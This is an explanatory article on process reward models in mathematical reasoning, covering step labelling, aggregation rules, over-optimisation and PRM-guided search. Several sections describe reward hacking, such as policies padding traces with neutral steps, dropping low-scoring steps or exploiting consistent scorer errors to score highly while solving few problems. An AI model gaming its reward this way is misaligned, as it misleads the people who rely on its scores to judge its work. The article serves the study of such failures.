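# Process reward models under attack: how they are stress-tested, how trained models exploit them, and how they can be made more robust

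## What a process reward model is and how it is used in training

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores the individual steps of a language model's written reasoning. It takes in a question and the steps so far, and outputs a score for the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. Developers can use these scores to choose the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions to a problem, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that training makes high-scoring steps more common. A known hazard of using them as a reward is that the language model may learn to write steps that score well without solving any more problems.

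Nearly all the research is on mathematics, where a final answer is easy to check. Most of it also uses a handful of public PRMs with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, because those are the ones outside researchers can download, attack and train against. The results may not carry over to larger models or other subjects.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

A *reasoning trace* is the sequence of steps a language model writes to reach an answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a trace that shows why the steps matter, because its answer is right but its reasoning is partly nonsense. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model calculates 6 masks a day, states that there are 2 days in a day, multiplies by 2 and gets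 12.

An *outcome reward model* gives such a trace a single score. Developers usually sample solutions, compare each final answer with the known one, and train the model to predict "correct" or "incorrect". Nobody has to read the solutions, but the face-mask trace enters the training data as a good example. A PRM scores each step separately, $r_i = R(\text{question}, \text{step}_1, \dots, \text{step}_i)$, and its training data include a label for each step, so the remark about days can count against the trace. Both kinds of model typically learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the model puts more probability on the wrong label. A *verifiable reward* uses a program instead of a learned model to check the final answer against a known answer, a test suite or a proof checker.

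Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training on final answers alone gave about as many wrong answers as training on full human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of those from the outcome-trained model contained a wrong step, against 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions. The outputs of their outcome reward model, which was trained only on final-answer labels, matched human step labels more often (85%) than they matched the final-answer labels (77%). The researchers suspected that recognising a sound step is easier than computing the answer, and warned that this result might hold only in domains like mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

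*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's follow-up, gave clearer evidence in favour of step labels. It used best-of-N selection, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. With 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems from MATH, a harder problem set, and beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. On recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. Because the two models had different training sets, the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical data, and the model trained with step labels still did better.

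### Where the labels come from

The first step labels came from human annotators. Uesato and colleagues asked theirs to mark the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that would have to be undone to reach the right solution. Steps before the mark count as correct and the rest as incorrect, so 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 labels. OpenAI's PRM800K is far larger, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Its annotators labelled a step *neutral* if it was reasonable, correct and easy to verify; *positive* if it also made progress; and *negative* otherwise. Because labelling is expensive, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that had wrong answers, which is a mild form of adversarial testing.

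Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, labelled steps without human annotators. To label a step, a second language model, the "completer", writes several continuations of the solution from that step (eight, in their experiments), and a program checks how many reach the known answer. These continuations are called Monte Carlo rollouts, after the general technique of estimating a quantity by random sampling. If two of the eight reach the answer, the step's soft label is 0.25, and its hard label is 1 because a single success is enough. The method produced labels for roughly 440,000 solutions.

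A rollout label doesn't directly measure whether a step is correct, though. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a PRM in the strict sense, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a *value model*, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Their scores can differ because a completer may recover from a wrong step, or may fail eight times after a good step in a hard problem. People call both kinds of model PRMs, which causes confusion.

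The third option is to have another model label the steps. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, prompted a 72-billion-parameter language model to check each step. The quality of such labels depends on the kind of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns question answering with a search engine, human checkers agreed with 84% of a model's step labels in a sample of 50 trajectories. But a second audit compared the labels with those of a frontier model, and agreement was high on final answers but barely better than chance on intermediate reasoning steps (a kappa of 0.12, where 1 is perfect).

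*LeanPRM* (2026) uses a formal proof checker to label steps, translating each one into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. This method can still mislabel steps. In one example, the mathematics is sound, but the step is labelled "incorrect" because the Lean translation uses a library lemma in a form the checker rejects. Labelling conventions also differ. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while other datasets allow a missing justification if the solution still holds. Two PRMs can therefore disagree about a step even when both work as intended.

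Zhang and colleagues compared the three main sources of step labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, which requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The PRM trained on 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5. The other two were trained on 860,000 samples each and scored 46.5 with model labels and 40.1 with rollout labels. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on rollout labels did best and the one trained on human labels did worst, but all three were within about a point of one another and none did better than a majority vote.

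The reversal occurs because best-of-N counts a selection as a success if the final answer is right, so a PRM that correctly marks down a lucky guess does not improve its score. A good best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence that a PRM can detect bad reasoning, which it must do once a language model is trained against it.

Four families of public PRM appear repeatedly in the literature. The ProcessBench scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, who also built the last family.

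- **Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B** learned from rollout labels, as above. F1: 31.5.
- **RLHFlow's PRMs**, two models of 8 billion parameters, follow Math-Shepherd's method with solutions from different generators. F1: 28.4 and 26.6.
- **Skywork-o1-Open-PRM**, from the company Skywork, comes in sizes of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both built on Qwen's mathematics models. F1: 36.4 and 42.1.
- **Qwen2.5-Math-PRM**, at 7 and 72 billion parameters, learned from rollout labels that survived a filter: the developers kept a solution only if the rollouts and a model judge agreed on where the error was. F1: 73.5 and 78.3.

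The gap between the last family and the others is large, but a better benchmark score does not make a model hard to fool. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public models with simple edits. The Math-Shepherd and Skywork models were most sensitive to one kind of edit, and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model was most sensitive to another.

### From step scores to a trace score

A PRM gives each step a *step score*. Ranking or rewarding whole solutions requires combining these into a single *trace score*, using a formula called the *aggregation rule*. For example, a trace of three steps might have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

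| Aggregation rule | Trace score |
|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 |
| Mean | 0.667 |
| Minimum | 0.3 |
| Last score | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.216 |

The minimum and the last score are equal here only because the lowest-scoring step comes last. If the 0.3 came first, the last score would be 0.8 or 0.9, but the minimum would still be 0.3.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that its step is correct, the product is the probability that the whole trace is correct, assuming the steps are independent, and the minimum is the score of the step most likely to be wrong. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which reached 78.2% against 77.6% for the minimum, and noted that it slightly penalises longer solutions. If the scores come from a value model, the 0.3 means that about three in ten continuations from this point would succeed. The earlier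 0.9 and 0.8 are older estimates of the same chance of success, so multiplying all three counts it three times. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for PRMs trained on rollout labels and the product or minimum for the others, and their best-of-N results support this.

They also found that for several public PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's and Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, the minimum score in a trace fell on the final step in more than 40% of cases. Because the final step usually contains the answer, such a model works much like an outcome reward model in practice.

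### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the *policy*. In a typical round of training, the policy writes several answers to a question, and a checker or a reward model scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the next round begins with the updated policy. Most recipes also penalize the policy for drifting from the starting model. This drift is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to every text and grows as those probabilities diverge.

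Two algorithms come up often. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect from each point in the text, and reinforces whatever does better than predicted. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops that network and compares several answers to the same question. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so GRPO makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely, with little effect on the middle two.

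In its basic form, GRPO reinforces or discourages every token (word fragment) in an answer equally. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter traces. But traces have grown longer, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO on whether its final answer was correct and without a learned reward model, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME competition. A single correct-or-incorrect signal then applies to all of those tokens. Deciding how much to encourage or discourage each step is the problem of *credit assignment*, and the main practical reason to use a PRM is that it helps with this.

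Step scores can help in training. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, using PPO with a reward at the end of each step and a small KL penalty. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model instead, its accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) gives the standard objective for step-level rewards as the expected sum of the rewards over all steps. A designer who uses a PRM with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm has therefore chosen the sum as the aggregation rule, perhaps without meaning to, even if earlier tests of that PRM used the minimum or the product. The trace in the running example earns 2.0 under this rule, and another high-scoring step would raise that total whether or not it helped.

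### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When a model is trained against a learned reward model, its true performance tends to rise with the score at first, then stall or fall while the score keeps climbing. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

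Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure the effect carefully. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. It labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller "proxy" models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked its gold score. The gold and proxy models were outcome reward models, trained on preferences between whole answers to general instructions.

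Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. The gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how fast they erode, with separate values for the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. If the curves hold far enough out, the gold score falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-N and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning, even though the proxy score is high.

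Training the proxy on more data raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, and larger proxies generally did better too. The KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, and at any given distance from the starting model the policy was no better than one trained without the penalty, so the effect resembled stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this finding might depend on their settings.

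Extra data justifies only a little more drift from the initial model, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), which repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the designer allows. Under this law, the sensible $K$ rises only with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

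Neither study involved step scores or a reward for correct mathematics. They give good reason to expect the rise and fall when a policy trains against a PRM, but they cannot be used to predict where the peak will be.

### Why step scores looked safer

Early PRM researchers hoped to make models safer as well as more accurate. Uesato and colleagues argued that feedback on the process removes an incentive to tamper. For example, an assistant trained on its users' overall satisfaction could raise its reward by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action as it comes, the later change in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not select for the nudge. Lightman and colleagues went further and called process supervision "inherently safer", because it rewards reasoning that humans endorse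 instead of using outcomes as a proxy for it. They also had some evidence. On the easiest fifth of their problems, the outcome model's choices got slightly worse as the number of samples grew, while the PRM's did not. The decline suggests that the outcome model scored some wrong solutions too highly.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Best-of-N only chooses among solutions that the original language model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes what the model writes with each round, so, as Pan and colleagues point out, the reward model must extrapolate to text further and further from its training data.

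The tampering argument also requires that each action be credited only with its own reward, not with rewards from later steps. Uesato and colleagues met this condition in their PRM training by treating each step as a separate episode. They generated 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and moved on to the next. An algorithm that maximises the sum of step scores does not meet the condition. In the running example, it credits the first step with 2.0, which includes the scores of all later steps, while the step-by-step method credits it with 0.9. Maximising the sum therefore makes it worthwhile again to take an early step that sets up easy points later.

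Process supervision may directly reward good reasoning when a careful person reads each step, but in training the reward comes from a model that imitates such a person. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that because a PRM is a learned verifier, it brings back at the level of steps the gameability that verifiable rewards had removed at the level of outcomes. Lightman and colleagues print some of their own PRM's mistakes. In one, a problem about two people exchanging balls from bags of five colours, the trace counts 5 favourable cases where there are 10, but the step sounds reasonable and the PRM accepts it.

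An outcome reward model gives an optimiser one score to raise, while a PRM gives it one for every step, and the policy controls how the steps are worded, where they are divided and how many there are. In the first phase of labelling for PRM800K, annotators helped to build solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made almost no progress. When Lightman and colleagues later scored solutions, they counted neutral steps as good. This was harmless when the score was the product of the step probabilities, because extra steps can never raise a product of probabilities. If the score is a sum instead, every neutral step the policy adds increases the reward.

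Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that PRMs are often the better choice for selecting and searching among solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where they may suffer severe reward hacking. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on AIME problems that reached PRM scores above 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right.

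## What the mathematics of step scores predicts

Some weaknesses of process reward models (PRMs) follow from arithmetic and probability, regardless of the model or how it was trained. Extra steps can raise a trace's score without improving the trace. Score changes unrelated to correctness make the scores less informative. Picking the highest-scoring candidate out of many tends to select one that the PRM has scored too high. Search experiments give an early check on this last claim because search uses a PRM's scores without any training.

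### Padding

*Padding* means adding steps that contribute nothing to the solution but receive good scores. Take a trace of $k$ steps with mean score $r$, and append $m$ steps with mean score $u$. The scores now add up to $kr + mu$, so the mean changes by

$$\frac{kr+mu}{k+m}-r=\frac{m}{k+m}(u-r).$$

The mean rises only if the added steps score above the old average, and it approaches $u$ without passing it. *EST-PRM* and *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) both state this result.

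The sum grows by $mu$ and has no upper limit, and even a step that scores 0.1 increases it. The minimum becomes the smaller of the old minimum and the lowest added score, so appending steps cannot raise it. The table shows the result of each rule for the trace with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, before and after adding three steps that score 0.9 each.

| Aggregation rule | Original trace | With three extra steps | With endless padding |
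|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 4.7 | no limit |
| Mean | 0.667 | 0.783 | approaches 0.9 |
| Last score | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0.216 | 0.157 | approaches 0 |

Padding can raise a solution's score even if the PRM makes no mistakes. A step that restates a known fact is correct, and a PRM that judges only correctness should score it highly. Restating a fact doesn't change the chance of reaching the right answer, so an accurate value model would give each extra step 0.3, the same as the step before. The mean would fall from 0.667 to 0.483 and the last score would stay at 0.3, but the sum would rise from 2.0 to 2.9.

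The formula assumes that adding steps does not change the existing scores. This holds for steps appended at the end, because a step's score does not depend on what comes after it. Padding inserted in the middle of a trace becomes part of the input for every later step and can raise or lower those steps' scores.

There are also other ways to raise the minimum. Deleting the step that scored 0.3 raises the example's minimum to 0.8, and rewording it so that it scores 0.7 raises the minimum to 0.7. A policy in training writes a new trace each time, so it can learn never to write the kind of step that scores badly, even if the solution needs it. Shihab and Afrin add that a PRM may give every wrong step a high score, in which case the minimum is high too.

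The minimum also favours short traces, because each added step is another chance of a low score. If step scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the minimum would average 0.25 for three steps and 0.09 for ten. A designer who switches from the sum to the minimum should therefore expect pressure towards too few steps instead of too many.

The sum does badly even when nobody pads solutions on purpose. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) sampled eight solutions per problem on 23 problem sets and used Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM to choose one. Choosing by the last score gave 72.7% accuracy, and the minimum, mean and product were all within a point of that. The sum gave 67.6%, which is below a simple majority vote (71.4%). On one set of questions from China's university entrance exam, the sum reached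 56.1% and the last score 75.8%. The sum probably does worse because it favors solutions with more steps, although the paper did not report the lengths of the solutions each rule chose. Choosing by the highest single step score also did poorly (68.8%), since one good step is little evidence that the others are correct.

### Score changes unrelated to correctness

Some edits, such as swapping two steps that do not depend on each other, leave a trace's answer and logic intact. These edits should not change the score, but in practice they often do. *EST-PRM* includes a theorem on how much these score changes weaken the Pearson correlation between score and correctness. This correlation is 0 when the two have no linear relationship and 1 when they match perfectly.

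Let $Y$ be 1 for a right trace and 0 for a wrong one. Let $S$ be the original score, with standard deviation $\sigma_S$, and let $S' = S + \eta$ be the score after the edit. The theorem assumes that the change $\eta$ averages zero and is uncorrelated with both $Y$ and $S$. The covariance between score and correctness then stays the same, because $\eta$ contributes nothing to it, while the variance of the scores grows from $\sigma_S^2$ to $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2$. Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so

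$$\frac{\rho(S',Y)}{\rho(S,Y)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_\eta^2/\sigma_S^2}}.$$

If the changes have the same variance as the original scores, a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.28. It halves to 0.20 if they have three times that variance.

The assumptions are strong, except for the zero average, which the result doesn't need because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation. This shift doesn't affect GRPO either, because it cancels out within each group of answers. The assumption about $S$ is hard to satisfy on a bounded scale, because a trace that scores 0.98 can fall a long way but can hardly rise.

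The assumption about $Y$ matters most, because an edit may raise the scores of wrong traces more than those of right ones. Suppose half the traces are right, right traces average 0.7, wrong ones average 0.5, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between score and correctness is then 0.45. If an edit raises the score of every wrong trace by 0.1 and doesn't change the right ones, the correlation drops to 0.24. Random changes that satisfy the theorem's assumptions would need a standard deviation of 0.35 to lower the correlation that much.

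Some of *EST-PRM*'s measurements don't fit these assumptions. One model's correlation rose after an edit, and for another, mainly the scores of wrong traces changed. The formula is more useful as a baseline. If the correlation falls further than the formula predicts from the size of the score changes, the edit probably favours wrong traces, and a policy could raise its reward by making it.

### Choosing the highest score

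A PRM's errors do more harm when something selects for high scores. Suppose each score equals a candidate's true value plus a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. One candidate is right, with a true value of 1, and the others are wrong, with a true value of 0. A typical wrong candidate scores around 0, but the best score among 10 wrong candidates averages about 0.77, and among 100 it averages about 1.25, because the highest score belongs to the candidate with the largest upward error. The right candidate's score averages 1 however many wrong candidates there are. At least one wrong candidate beats it about a third of the time when there are 10, and about two-thirds of the time when there are 100.

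Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turn this extreme-value effect into a limit on how many candidates a search should consider. The largest of $n-1$ errors grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln (n-1)}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors. Setting this equal to the gap $\Delta$ in true value between right and wrong candidates gives a maximum useful pool of

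$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the example, $\Delta = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, so the limit is about 8. Halving the error to 0.25 raises the limit to almost 3,000, which is why Dalal and colleagues advise working on a better scorer instead of a wider search. The approximation underestimates the limit, because the average best score among wrong candidates doesn't pass 1 until there are about 27 of them.

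The calculation is also pessimistic because it adds wrong candidates while keeping only one right one. Sampling more solutions to the same problem usually produces more of both. If the pool grows from 1 right and 10 wrong candidates to 10 right and 100 wrong, some right candidates also get lucky errors, and the chance that the top scorer is right rises from 66% to about 93%. With independent normal errors of equal size and a constant share of right candidates, enlarging the pool never makes the top pick less accurate on average, because a higher score is always stronger evidence that a candidate is right. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is a lower bound and that search may keep helping beyond it.

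Random error of this kind therefore can't explain a fall in accuracy as the pool grows, but errors that consistently favour particular wrong answers can. Suppose 1 candidate in 10 is right, but 1 in 100 is wrong in a way that makes the PRM score it around 3. A pool of 10 contains at least one of these high-scoring wrong answers about 10% of the time. A pool of 300 contains at least one about 95% of the time, and it usually wins. Accuracy first improves as the pool grows and then collapses, much like the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Consistent errors are also more dangerous than random ones in reinforcement learning, because a policy can learn to repeat whatever triggers them.

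### Errors that build up over a solution

Best-of-N uses the scores once, at the end. In PRM-guided search, a language model writes several versions of the next step, the PRM scores each resulting partial solution, and the search continues from the best. Greedy search keeps one partial solution at a time, while beam search keeps several (the *beam width*).

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) prove a lower bound on how often greedy search goes wrong. A partial solution is *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. The theorem assumes that the PRM's score at step $t$ equals the true value plus a bounded bias and an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and that neither the bound on the bias nor $\sigma_t$ grows at later steps.

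Suppose the candidates at some step include $N^{\star}$ viable partial solutions and $N^{-}$ non-viable ones. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest lead, bias included, that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one. Then for any number $\lambda$,

$$P(\text{greedy search picks a non-viable candidate}) \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^{\star}}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Gamma+\lambda}{\sigma_t}\right)^{N^{-}}\right],$$

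where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The proof looks at one particular way to fail. The factor before the brackets is the probability that no viable candidate has an error above $\lambda$. The bracketed factor is the probability that at least one non-viable candidate has an error above $\Gamma+\lambda$, enough to make up the lead and still come out ahead. The errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply. Because the bound holds for every $\lambda$, one can use whichever value makes it largest.

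With the numbers from the earlier example (one viable candidate, $\Gamma = 1$, $\sigma_t = 0.5$), the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at least 16% with 10 non-viable candidates and 45% with 100. The actual rates are 34% and 68%.

A wider beam helps because the search fails only if non-viable candidates fill every place in the beam. For a beam of width $w$, the bracketed factor becomes the probability that at least $w$ non-viable candidates clear the bar. Keeping four partial solutions instead of one lowers the guaranteed failure rate in the 100-candidate case from 45% to 28%.

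Greater depth, by contrast, makes a search more likely to fail. A search that has lost its last viable partial solution cannot reach the right answer, so the chances of surviving each step multiply. If every step carries at least a 5% risk of this loss, the chance of surviving 20 steps is at most $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The theorem shows only that these risks accumulate, even though the PRM's errors stay level or shrink. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that non-viable partial solutions become increasingly likely to receive spuriously high scores at greater depth.

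Joo and Klabjan also account for the language model that writes the candidates. If each candidate is viable with probability $p$, the chance that none of $N$ candidates is viable is $(1-p)^N$. Increasing $N$ makes this less likely but also adds non-viable candidates that might score well by luck. The theorem doesn't determine which effect is larger. The result also matters less for a model that corrects its own mistakes, because a partial solution with a wrong step is still viable if the model can recover from it.

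Small scoring errors can build up even if the search never simply picks the highest-scoring option. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) construct a toy task of writing strings from the letters a, b and c without using c. An ideal procedure would choose a and b equally often. If the scorer overrates strings that end in a by 10%, a procedure that draws each letter in proportion to its score will choose a 52.4% of the time. Over 100 letters that is about 2 extra a's, too few to notice. Over 10,000 letters it is about 238 extra, when chance alone would cause a deviation of around 50. The drift becomes easier to detect roughly in proportion to the square root of the length.

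Their remedy is to let the procedure occasionally delete the last step, with probabilities that depend on the scores. They prove that this stops the damage from growing with length for a broad class of errors. Their experiments include bracket-matching and Python test cases, so how well the method works for long mathematical solutions is an open question. They also show that beam search can go wrong even when the scores contain no errors.

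### What happens in search experiments

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRM-guided beam search with repeated sampling, where the model writes complete solutions independently. They used two 7-billion-parameter language models and trained PRMs on Math-Shepherd's labels. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one solution is right. Guided search had clearly higher coverage than repeated sampling with one solution per problem, but clearly lower coverage with 32. The table gives the difference in coverage between guided search and repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH.

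| Difficulty level | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +2.5 | −37.8 |

As the theory predicts, the losses are largest on the harder problems, where viable partial solutions are scarce. Yu and colleagues also examined failed searches guided by value models trained on final answers, using rollouts to decide which partial solutions were viable. In 77% to 89% of these failures, the search had found viable partial solutions at some step and discarded them all.

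They then varied the number of candidates for the first step, up to 256. With more candidates, more problems had a viable first step, but the verifiers' success at keeping one barely improved, levelled off or fell. Where it fell, the verifiers must have consistently overrated some kinds of wrong step, because independent errors of equal size can't fully explain a fall.

Coverage is a demanding measure for guided search, though, because it is higher when solutions are more varied, and 32 solutions that grew from a few shared beginnings are less varied than 32 independent ones. It is the right measure if a proof checker or test suite can pick out the correct solution afterwards. Otherwise, the system still needs a way to choose among the 32. Yu and colleagues also suspected that noisy and missing labels in the Math-Shepherd data had weakened their PRMs.

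Cinquin and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer instead, and found no advantage for guided search. Beam search reached 71.9%, compared with 72.7% for best-of-8, and generated about two and a half times as much text. Monte Carlo tree search, which completes partial solutions and uses the scores of the complete ones to decide where to search next, reached 71.2% with about eleven times as much text. Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. Greedy search did no better with 20 candidates per step (71.2%) than with 6 (71.6%).

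In their measurements, the correlation between score and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier, which supports Joo and Klabjan's assumption that early scores are less reliable. This may explain the result, because guided search has to act on those early scores, while best-of-8 waits for complete solutions. The PRM was also far from perfect at picking a correct complete solution, although at least one of the eight was correct for 79.8% of problems. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one language model with one PRM, so other pairs may behave differently.

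Dalal and colleagues had better results with guided search. They tested beam widths of up to 4, with 16 candidates per step at the widest setting, on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. Guided by Math-Shepherd's PRM, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gained 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 percentage points over writing a single solution. When the search used the models' own confidence in their text instead of the PRM, one model's accuracy stayed flat and the other two lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. This fits the idea that noisier scores stop being useful sooner, but it doesn't test the formula for $\hat n$, because they didn't measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$, and wider searches needed too much compute for them to look for the point where the PRM stops helping.

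These results conflict less than they seem to, because Dalal and colleagues compared guided search against a single solution, and Yu and colleagues also found a large gain in that comparison. The advantage disappears when repeated sampling or best-of-N gets the same number of attempts.

The PRM's training also matters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares PRMs built on newer Qwen3 models, using a beam search that keeps four partial solutions and generates 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. With the larger PRMs, the paper's own training method had an especially clear lead in wider searches. Its lead over a value model trained on final answers reached 4.9% with 12 continuations. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels (machine-generated guesses at the step labels) did much worse, and its results varied more with search width.

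### Maximin search

One possible remedy for following the scores too closely is to choose partial solutions at random, with better odds for higher scores. When Yu and colleagues did this with their value models, the success rate at keeping a viable partial solution rose in every setting they tried, by as much as 11.8 percentage points. On the harder problem sets, choosing almost uniformly generally worked better, which suggests that the rankings there were of little use.

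Joo and Klabjan's *maximin search* is more selective. Ordinary beam search keeps the $m$ partial solutions with the highest scores. Maximin search looks for the set $Q$ of $m$ partial solutions that maximises

$$\sum_{i\in Q} s_i \;-\; B\sqrt{\sum_{i\in Q}\sum_{j\in Q}K_{ij}},$$

where $s_i$ is a PRM score and $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of two partial solutions, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The similarities come from the PRM's internal representations of the text. If all $m$ choices are identical, the square root equals $m$. If they are all completely different, it is only $\sqrt m$. The penalty therefore discourages the search from keeping several versions of the same idea.

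Suppose the search can keep two partial solutions, and $B$ is 0.3. Two nearly identical solutions score 0.90 and 0.88, and a completely different one scores 0.80. Beam search keeps the similar pair. Under the maximin rule, that pair has a value of $1.78 - 0.3\times 2 = 1.18$, while the solutions scoring 0.90 and 0.80 have a combined value of $1.70 - 0.3\times 1.41 = 1.28$, so maximin search keeps the second pair.

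The name refers to maximising the worst case. Joo and Klabjan assume that the PRM makes similar errors on similar text, and $B$ limits how large the errors can be and how abruptly they can change. The penalty then equals the largest amount by which the PRM could have overrated the set, so the rule picks the set with the highest guaranteed total. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the algorithm builds a good one and improves it by swapping members. It sets $B$ from how much the step scores vary within a trace, and adds about 0.3% to the running time.

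Joo and Klabjan's theorem assumes independent errors, whereas maximin search protects against errors that similar solutions share. If no two partial solutions had anything in common, the penalty would be $B\sqrt m$ for every possible set, and maximin search would pick the same partial solutions as beam search. Shared errors are the consistent errors that can make accuracy fall as a search widens, so maximin search arguably targets the cause of that fall better than the theorem suggests.

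Joo and Klabjan tested it with two small language models and Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM on four problem sets, with up to 16 or 64 partial solutions at a time. They report an average gain of 17% to 35% over ordinary PRM-guided beam search, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings. Those figures need some unpacking:

- The gains are relative, and the full results average out at about 17%, the bottom of the range.
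- Most of that comes from the AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each. The largest gain, a doubling from 4.4% to 8.9%, is a difference of little more than one problem. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, the average gain was about 2 percentage points.
- Four of the 14 best results are ties, and plain best-of-N shares the top place in all four.
- The paper's text and its main results table disagree on some of the AIME 2024 scores.

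The evidence that maximin search improves on ordinary guided search is therefore reasonable but thin, and its advantage over best-of-N is smaller still.

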